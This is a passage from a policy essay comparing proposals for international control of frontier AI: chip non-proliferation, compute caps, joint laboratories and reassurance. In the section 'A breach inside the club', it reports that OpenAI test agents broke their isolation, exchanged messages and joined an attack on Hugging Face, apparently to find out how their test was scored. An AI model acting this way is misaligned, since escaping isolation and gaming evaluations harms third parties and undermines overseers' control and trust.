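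The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half. If so, Epoch's four months could be nearer to eight. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

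How much such a lag helps depends on the threat. In military competition, a state may be content if its rival is always six months behind. But a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists. Against that threat, the lag only gives defenders time to prepare.

Chip controls probably account for some of that time. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It is a little discouraging that such a large advantage is worth only months.

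### Does AI favour attackers?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage over defenders in the areas that worry them most. An engineered pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. Power grids and water plants run old software that their owners can't easily update, because the systems must never stop or the software's maker has gone out of business. Programs that update often, such as web browsers, should be easier to defend.

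Epoch AI published an experiment in October 2026 that makes even browsers look less safe. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the hole. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. But the developers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and updating users' browsers, so the experiment shows a weakness in how they release updates but doesn't prove that attackers must win.

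Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

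The case for restriction is stronger in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by December 2025 models were outperforming experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. That is still some way from making a weapon, but the human immune system can't be patched like software. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree never to allow the release of weights for models that match expert virologists. A ban this narrow ought to be easier to negotiate than most, since neither the United States nor China would have to give up a model it wanted for itself.

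Partial restriction can also backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state with less computing power and serious enemies may skip safety work to keep up.

### Does the incentive to take risks fall?

Extra nuclear warheads add little to a state's security once it has enough to deter an attack, and these diminishing returns made the START limits possible. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, a tenth of them would survive a surprise attack, and 50 survivors are enough to deter one. The state already has twice what it needs, and another hundred warheads would add only ten survivors. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported the START limits by keeping the number of nuclear states down, so neither superpower needed extra warheads to deter additional ones.

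They can imagine something similar for AI. Researchers might learn to make one class of systems reliably safe, and developers might then see little to gain from building riskier ones. Non-proliferation could then be enough. But if taking a bit more risk always produces a more useful system, non-proliferation only reduces the number of people taking that risk.

A simple model shows the difference. If *n* developers each have a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

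1 − (1 − r)^(nT)

The figures below are invented, and in the last row *r* changes from year to year.

| Developers | Yearly risk from each | Chance of a catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1% | 87% |
| Two | 1% | 33% |
| Two, racing each other | 5% | 87% |
| Two | 1% at first, then halving every year | 4% |

Cutting the number of developers from ten to two greatly reduces the risk, but a race between the two can cancel the whole reduction. Even without a race, if each developer poses a steady 1 per cent risk per year, their combined risk reaches 87 per cent over a century.

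Which row AI resembles depends partly on how valuable a lead is. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so remove the security that let the superpowers relax. They fear that officials who dread falling behind would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their own AI. In 1945, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere to be no higher than three in a million.

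In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that no state could rely on AI to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because it could never rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could survive falling behind in AI and has less reason to gamble. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear could still lead them to gamble.

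Fearon may well be right about nuclear war, but the incentive could remain high for AI, because companies also race for customers. There doesn't seem to be an AI equivalent of having enough warheads. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

### A breach inside the club

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company that was entitled to its chips. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

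Controls on spread would not have prevented any of this, because no one had stolen OpenAI's weights and OpenAI hadn't sold chips to a forbidden customer. Strict controls might have made the defence harder, since Hugging Face relied partly on an open Chinese model, although it could perhaps have used a closed one.

A developer can lose control of its own system whether two states have the technology or twenty, though one breach with limited damage isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely and doesn't show that competition was to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this danger, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. Even a tenfold speed-up would squeeze ten years of progress into one, and they think a developer who pushed this as fast as possible would probably lose control. Only the leading states and companies would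 have the computing power to try it.

The norms of use in NPT+ are supposed to cover what members do with the technology, but a norm against using AI in certain attacks wouldn't have stopped an accident in testing. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. These standards could reassure a rival, but they wouldn't make laboratories safer either.

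### Deterrence for great powers, non-proliferation for everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that non-proliferation can't restrain great powers, and they would use it only against terrorists and small rogue states. For great powers they propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

A state that races for dominance in AI threatens its rivals because it might succeed or might lose control of the AI, so they have good reason to disable the project before it finishes. They can bribe insiders, corrupt the training data, hack the cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to spies and hackers. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project, even without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers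 are already in this position, but want to make it more stable through clear warnings, remote data centres and agreements not to fortify them.

Deterrence and non-proliferation support each other. Deterrence only works on governments that respond to threats, so advanced chips must stay out of the hands of groups that don't respond to them. Great powers also share an interest in this. The United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Cold War, and it could encourage China to guard its AI chips for the same reason.

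In effect, sabotage would replace the missing third condition by making a risky project less profitable. Suppose a project would succeed with probability *p*, bring a gain *G* and cost *C*, and that rivals would disable it with probability *m*. A government goes ahead if

p(1 − m)G > C

If *p* is 50 per cent, *G* is 100 and *C* is 20, the rivals must be able to stop at least 60 per cent of such projects. If *G* rises to 400, they must be able to stop at least 90 per cent. Deterrence therefore has to be more reliable when dominance looks more valuable.

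Deterrence also requires rivals to tell whether a data centre is being used to seek dominance or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. This brings back the problem of verification that non-proliferation was meant to avoid, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Deterrence also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because foreign governments had no reason to intervene beforehand in a company's test of hacking skills.

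### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield thinks chip controls could support something closer to the nuclear system. He outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. The members would build it up in stages:

1. A registry gives each advanced chip an identity and records every sale. Six companies could start it, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.
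2. Random audits check that chips are where the registry puts them, and the last recorded owner answers for any that are missing.
3. Manufacturers add features to the chips themselves, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members stop supplying states that don't meet the agency's standards, until they comply.

He gives several reasons to think this could last. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. Chips become outdated so fast that a state can't simply stockpile them. And states that regulate their own laboratories won't want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts them, much as governments resent tax havens.

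Unlike export controls, the agreement would restrict the club's own members. They would have to assess the risks of large training runs in advance, and independent testers would examine models before release. But other members would struggle to enforce these rules against the United States, home of Nvidia and the ally most of them rely on for protection. Belfield also expects the agency to begin without China. Chinese companies would face none of these rules and could go on publishing their models.

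He acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms replaced large amounts of computing power. He also argued that no start-up or open-source group could afford a frontier training run by 2030. He may be right, but the high cost of frontier training offers less protection if outsiders can reach the same level six months later for much less money.

### The case against the nuclear framework

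Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They regard the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if buyers can't get the product elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but chips do so only for now, because smugglers already move them, China has a strong incentive to make its own, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. Export controls can gain time, but a government needs a plan for using it.

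They also think AI is useful in too many ways to confine. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If a slightly older open model is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the newest ones achieves little.

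Later evidence supports that last point. By August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged the open Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The argument about chips is less settled, because Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found a correlation above 95 per cent between computing power and test scores.

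Horowitz and Kahn prefer to rely on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the organisation that sets rules for civil aviation. These suit medical software or self-driving cars, but they depend on members wanting compatible rules, and a government racing for a military advantage may not want them. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention, another of Horowitz and Kahn's models.

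Horowitz and Kahn are least persuasive on weapons of mass destruction. They write that AI may make these weapons easier to acquire, but so does awarding more physics doctorates, which nobody regulates like weapons. However, a university needs years to train each physicist, while a criminal can copy a model file in minutes. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence, if it arrived, might bring the sudden and lasting advantage they say AI lacks.

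### Would promised access hold the outsiders?

A non-proliferation regime for AI would divide the world into states that build advanced systems and states that ask to use them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable. Belfield expects that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent it if their access to chips depended on other countries' approval.

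Guaranteed benefits can persuade a weaker state to drop out of a race, as one of Emery-Xu's co-authors has argued elsewhere. But the guarantee is hard to make credible for AI, because a company can switch off a customer's access in minutes, whereas a nuclear reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel inside it. A government deciding whether to rely on the club would remember the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models and Washington's limits on rented computing power.

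A state outside the club can also use open models. AISI says their benefits include letting users keep their data at home and preventing the developer from later changing or withdrawing what they have downloaded. A state loses less by being excluded if it can use a free model that is some months out of date, but the club then has less to offer it. Promised access would probably satisfy a small state with a powerful ally to protect it. A state that could nearly build its own frontier models would want more, perhaps a security guarantee or a place in the club.

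China is the hardest case. Its companies publish the leading open models, and only its government could easily stop them, but the American controls treat that government as an outsider.

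## What could make a cap or an international monopoly acceptable?

Under a cap or an international monopoly, China could help to run the rules instead of living under somebody else's. But Washington and Beijing would each have to prefer that to racing. The history of nuclear weapons suggests four questions that a cautious government would ask about any proposal:

- Could a rival cheat for long enough to matter before anyone noticed?
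- Could a rival capture the body in charge?
- What would the leading state give up?
- Where would each state stand if the regime collapsed?

The proposals so far tend to do well on one question by doing badly on another.

### A cap run by two countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely. They think this might take decades.

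The draft limits how much computing may be used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

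Further training of existing models has a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP. These limits would require the leading laboratories to stop some of what they already do. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

Under a second rule, anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone who obeyed the rule on chips would need a long time to break the rule on training.

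Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the treaty but would have no vote unless they gained a Council seat. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, so the cap includes a non-proliferation regime. The members would respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions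 first, and could go as far as disrupting a dangerous project themselves.

The two vetoes guard against capture by a hostile majority, which Moscow feared in 1946, because a council of two that acts by consensus has no majority. Deadlock would be less dangerous than under the Baruch Plan because the existing limits would stay in force. But the limits need to fall as better algorithms make each calculation more useful, and the head of the technical body could lower them alone for only 30 days. A member that wanted the cap to weaken could refuse to agree to any change. The Council also approves "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, so the consensus rule alone would let either country block an inspection on its own territory. This is one reason the drafters want both countries to keep using their own intelligence services.

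The drafters admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect a leading state to refuse to do. But the drafters also estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Giving up such a short lead would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up the nuclear monopoly would have been in 1946, though a government may not see it that way.

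If the treaty collapsed, each country would still have its chips at home and could start training again. That favours the country with the most chips, currently the United States. But the chips would also help a country cheat on the treaty. The drafters concede that dismantling the chips and the factories would lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, whereas leaving them in place might make it dangerously short. They chose to leave the hardware in place so that people could keep using today's AI.

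How long inspectors would have to catch a violation depends on what a state could hide. The drafters think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to conceal and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest they expect the services to find, could break the 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day at full speed. It could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Biden administration required companies to report their training runs, in about four months, or eight at a more realistic half speed. Inspectors would therefore have less than a year to find the site, and would need to find it early enough for somebody to act.

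### Ideas are harder to police than chips

A fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable AI with less of it. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which the treaty allows without approval, could in a little over four years produce an AI as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. The drafters would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They say banning research is normally a bad idea, but think this ban is necessary.

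Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, later asked how governments could check that nobody was doing the banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible methods, some of them not yet usable. It also cites the awkward finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Under the treaty, anyone could own twice that much without telling the inspectors.

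Verification isn't hopeless, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes larger computing clusters, which are easier to find. The people who can advance frontier AI also probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and reward those who report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work full time inside the main AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Governments could also use lie detectors, although scientists have never established that they work reliably for screening.

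Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a crude assumption, the four years would become about 40 at 10 per cent, and longer at lower levels. Whether the cap lasts for years or decades depends heavily on this guess, which he calls speculative.

Anyone could copy an AI system that does research, and small systems could run on ordinary computers, so a list of human researchers would no longer cover everyone and everything able to do the research. But inspectors could monitor an AI system far more closely than the law would let them monitor a person.

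Verification also has to avoid giving away too much, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this problem might arise with AI. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do military work. Even a series of bare reports that a laboratory is complying could reveal how often it runs experiments. A state would also have to consider what a rival's future AI could work out from data the rival had stored years before.

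Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

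The loop is more a plausible theory than an established finding, and a well-designed factory sensor broke a similar loop under the INF Treaty. For AI, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a government.

Daley also analyses a smaller bargain than a cap, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. The leader could keep its lead and would lose only some secrecy. He expects this to appeal to both sides only if neither thinks a temporary lead could become permanent.

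### One laboratory for everybody

A monopoly offers states something in return for restraint, namely a share in the strongest AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found several that would reserve the largest training runs for a joint laboratory. Under a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge, no state or company could train a model with more than 10²³ FLOP. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory could go up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, 250 times as far, and nobody could go beyond that. The laboratory would also study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Another proposal, for a Multinational AGI Consortium, would start the laboratory's monopoly at 10²⁴. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental task as well as a human.)

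Proposals still differ widely on the compute threshold at which regulation would begin. Those that Scholefield and colleagues compare range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000.

A joint laboratory needs almost everything a cap needs, because somebody still has to make sure nobody else is training large models. It also gives a rival much more to capture. The technical body in the MIRI draft would hold information about other people's computers, whereas a joint laboratory would hold better AI than any of its members had. If the arrangement collapsed, the host country could take the building, the chips and perhaps the models.

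*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, works out in more detail who would own such a project. It argues that the satellite organisation Intelsat seems a closer match for a joint AI project than the usual models, the wartime bomb project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would mostly serve commercial purposes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project owned by a small group of democratic countries, with each country's votes depending on its share. The United States would hold 52 per cent. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project and split control of the computers and model weights among themselves. The main aims are at least a temporary monopoly and some protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship.

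The American share matters a great deal. Suppose that a decision needs *Q* per cent of the votes. The United States can pass it alone if

Q ≤ 52

and the other members can pass it without the United States only if

Q ≤ 48

so under any rule that requires a majority, Washington can block everything. With a simple majority it can also decide everything. If a decision needed 60 per cent, it would have to find another 8 points among its partners. The United States would have little reason to fear capture, but a 52 per cent share does little to restrain the leading country, which is the proposal's other aim. That would depend on supermajority rules and on how well the members could protect their part of the computers and weights.

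Weighted votes alone may not be enough to bring in the United States. *Lit review of some international organisations* points out that the International Seabed Authority failed to attract the United States without weighted votes. But the Senate kept the country out even after the voting rules changed in 1994, so votes can't have been the only obstacle. ITER, a project to develop nuclear fusion, is a more encouraging example because it shows that rivals can share an expensive machine, at least when it isn't a weapon. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. The EU has 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10, although many decisions need unanimity.

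Security is a serious weakness of a joint international project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights without government help. A joint project would have help from several governments, but it would also have to vet staff from several countries. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea undesirable.

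The founders would share the costs and presumably the profits. The design is also meant to make cooperation attractive to states outside the group, but those states would give up their own frontier models in return for benefits that others could withdraw.

The United States could accept this plan fairly easily because the plan leaves it in charge. To China, the plan would look more like non-proliferation with a smaller club than an international monopoly. China could not be a founder, and a body in which it had no vote would forbid it to train frontier models. The plan would work only if the members could stop China from training them anyway.

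Forethought is cautious about its own idea of an international AGI project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* discusses the risks of bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and does not assume that such a project would be better than well-regulated private companies. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the research as closer to work in progress and says that Forethought has no current plans to take it further.

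### Keys and kill switches

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss two safeguards that might make capture less frightening. One would give several states a key to the computers, so that a large training run could start only if all of them agreed, much as two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other keys to a third party's computers than to their own, so the idea suits a monopoly better than a cap. The MIRI draft uses inspectors instead of keys, and those from both countries must sign before a medium-sized run can begin.

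Keys are more useful here than vetoes were in 1946. A Security Council veto could protect a violator, whereas a key can only stop the machines from running, so a quarrel among the members would leave the data centre idle. That would delay useful work, and a state that was secretly ahead elsewhere might be happy to keep everyone else's machines idle.

The number of keys needed for a run also matters. If five powers hold keys but a run needs only three, three friendly powers can use the laboratory without the other two, and the fear of capture returns. Requiring all five keys ensures that none of the powers can be left out.

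Nobody has yet shown that such keys would be secure. Each state would have to examine the technology closely to trust it, and might learn how to interfere with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes chips that stop working without a fresh licence, says that some mechanisms built into hardware are not ready to use. If the keys controlled only training, a member that stole a finished model's weights could run them on its own machines.

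The other safeguard, which needs no new technology, is to put the monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them. Each power would then have what Emery-Xu and colleagues call a "killswitch". They suggest that a believable threat of a conventional attack might be enough to restore the balance of power. Something similar already exists by accident, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and several powers could attack it.

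They add that states could use the idea outside a monopoly by promising to keep large data centres visible and vulnerable. In the ABM Treaty, each side made a comparable promise not to hide things from the other's satellites.

Vulnerable sites would make the fourth question easier to answer, since a state that lost control of the laboratory could at least destroy it to keep it from a rival. But the threat would fail if somebody had already copied the models to another country. It would also let the most nervous member end the arrangement, perhaps over a false alarm, and it would put the laboratory's staff at risk of attack. A remote site with few staff would put fewer people at risk, but it wouldn't solve the other two problems.

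### Agree early, or verify first?

When states don't know who will win, they have more reason to accept limits. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a state, that losing it costs 100, and that a reliable cap is worth 20. If *p* is the state's estimate of its chance of winning, it prefers the cap when

100p − 100(1 − p) < 20

which means when *p* is below 60 per cent. Two evenly matched states would both accept, but a leader that put its chances at 70 per cent would refuse. If each thought it had a 65 per cent chance, both would refuse, although they can't both be right. Leaders do make this mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that President Truman insisted the Soviet Union would "never" build its own bomb, despite Robert Oppenheimer's arguments to the contrary.

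Now suppose that inspectors can't detect much, and that fear of cheating lowers the cap's value from 20 to −10. A race with even odds is worth 0, so evenly matched states would now rather race. They might accept a cap if they could check on each other, but by the time they can, one of them may have pulled ahead and lost interest.

States are also more likely to accept a cap if they believe the race is dangerous. If both governments expected to lose an average of 40 to accidents in the race, a state would refuse a reliable cap only if it were more than 80 per cent sure of winning. The MIRI drafters are counting on roughly this effect. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025, but expect leaders who understood the risk to change their minds.

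The drafters rely on a 2024 estimate that chips able to report on their own use, and to resist secret tampering by a government, would take two to five years to develop. A year later, they had seen no significant progress. They hope that once the technology is ready, companies could adapt existing chips within another one or two years, provided somebody already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the machines.

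Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that waiting has its own risk. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms, the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips in unknown places, training spread over many small clusters, a society that depends on AI |
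| Reversible | 4 | States that refuse inspection, the influence of AI companies, weak enforcement |

Most of the political obstacles are in the last row, and most of the technical ones are higher up. A government that refuses inspection this year can accept it in five years, but knowledge of an algorithm can't be erased. A dangerous model would be particularly hard to take back because, although training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, it could then run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

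Barnett also reports estimates of faster progress in algorithms, with the computing needed for the same result falling by up to a factor of sixty each year. At that rate, the gap between the treaty's two thresholds would close in little more than a year instead of four.

His ratings are judgements, not measurements, and he admits that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has passed. He is also one of the four drafters of the MIRI treaty, so his paper isn't independent support for it. But his distinction between political and technical obstacles seems right, and it is a strong reason to take less demanding steps before governments agree on more demanding ones.

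Emery-Xu and colleagues object to an early cap. If size is an advantage in AI development, one developer may pull so far ahead that the others give up and the race ends by itself. A cap would prevent this by keeping many states close together, all near the point of a dangerous advance and tempted to cheat. So far, however, open models have stayed within months of the leading ones, which suggests that no developer is close to such a lead.

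Governments could also work on verification before they agree on any limit. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Verification methods for AI would have to be developed much faster. Neither a joint test of monitoring equipment nor a national register of large chip clusters would require the leading state to slow down. The MIRI drafters likewise suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a similarly modest step. None of this would persuade a state confident in its lead to accept a cap, but if an accident or a close race changed its mind, a cap could be put in place sooner.

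### Reassurance without a treaty

If the leading state refuses every limit, a rival that expects to lose may attack before the race is over. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do about this risk without an agreement. It would try to convince other states that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper does not propose that the United States slow down.

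They describe two kinds of evidence. A costly signal is an action that would be damaging for a government with bad intentions, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A foreclosure guarantee would make an attack on other states very difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wanted. The measures they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and tightening internal rules on who may use the most powerful systems.

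Costly signals face two difficulties. First, AI might make a country so powerful that the costs restraining it today no longer matter to it. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. Second, intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may want more once he can have it. A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option itself, so it would not depend on costs or intentions in this way.

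Patell and Guest think that reassurance would be hard if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, and that it might then take technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy work. With more uncertainty it becomes easier. Suppose that a rival puts the chance that AI can give one country such power at *a*, the chance that the United States is on course to get it at *b*, and the chance that it would then use it against the rival at *c*. If the rival would lose *H* in that case and a preventive attack costs *C*, it attacks when

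abcH > C

In an invented example, *a* and *b* are each 50 per cent, *c* is 40 per cent, *H* is 100 and *C* is 8. The left-hand side is 10, which is more than *C*, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers *c* to 20 per cent, the left-hand side falls to 5 and the rival holds back. But if the rival were certain of *a* and *b*, the United States would have to bring *c* below 8 per cent, and a promise is unlikely to achieve that.

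Reassurance requires less of the leader than any of the treaties, and there is no international body to capture. But it doesn't end the race or remove the danger that a laboratory loses control of its own AI, and an anxious rival would still have reason to hurry.

### The proposals compared

In the table, "leader" means the United States and "rival" means China. The last column shows what each proposal relies on but nobody has yet tested against a determined state.

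| Proposal | Can a rival cheat? | Can a rival capture the body? | What does the leader give up? | Where does each state stand after a collapse? | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap | Yes, with a hidden data centre or small experiments | Hardly, as both countries have a veto, but it can block changes | Its lead and its largest training runs | Both still have chips, and the leader has more | Finding hidden clusters, policing research |
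| Advance notice of large runs | Yes, by hiding a run or splitting it up | Less to gain, as the body only handles reports | Some secrecy | Much as before | Reports that reveal nothing else |
| Joint laboratory | Yes, as under a cap | Yes, and it would gain the strongest AI | Its own frontier models | The host country may be ahead | Shared control, protection against theft |
| Intelsat-style project | Yes, as China stays outside | No, as the leader has 52 per cent of the votes | Some control over its own AI, shared with partners | The leader is probably ahead, but its partners may keep some of the technology | Split control of weights, a ban on outsiders |
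| Keys held by several states | Yes, on machines without the locks | Not if every key is necessary, but it can block any run | The freedom to train when it likes | Depends on who can remove the locks | Locks that a state can inspect but not break |
| Vulnerable data centres | Yes, by copying models elsewhere first | Yes, but the others could destroy the site | Safety from attack for the shared site | Nobody keeps the site, unless copies survive | Whether the threat would prevent capture or cause a war |
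| Reassurance by the leader | No treaty to break, but the leader may go back on its word | No body to capture | Some freedom in how it uses AI | The leader is still ahead | Promises that outlast a change of power or of president |
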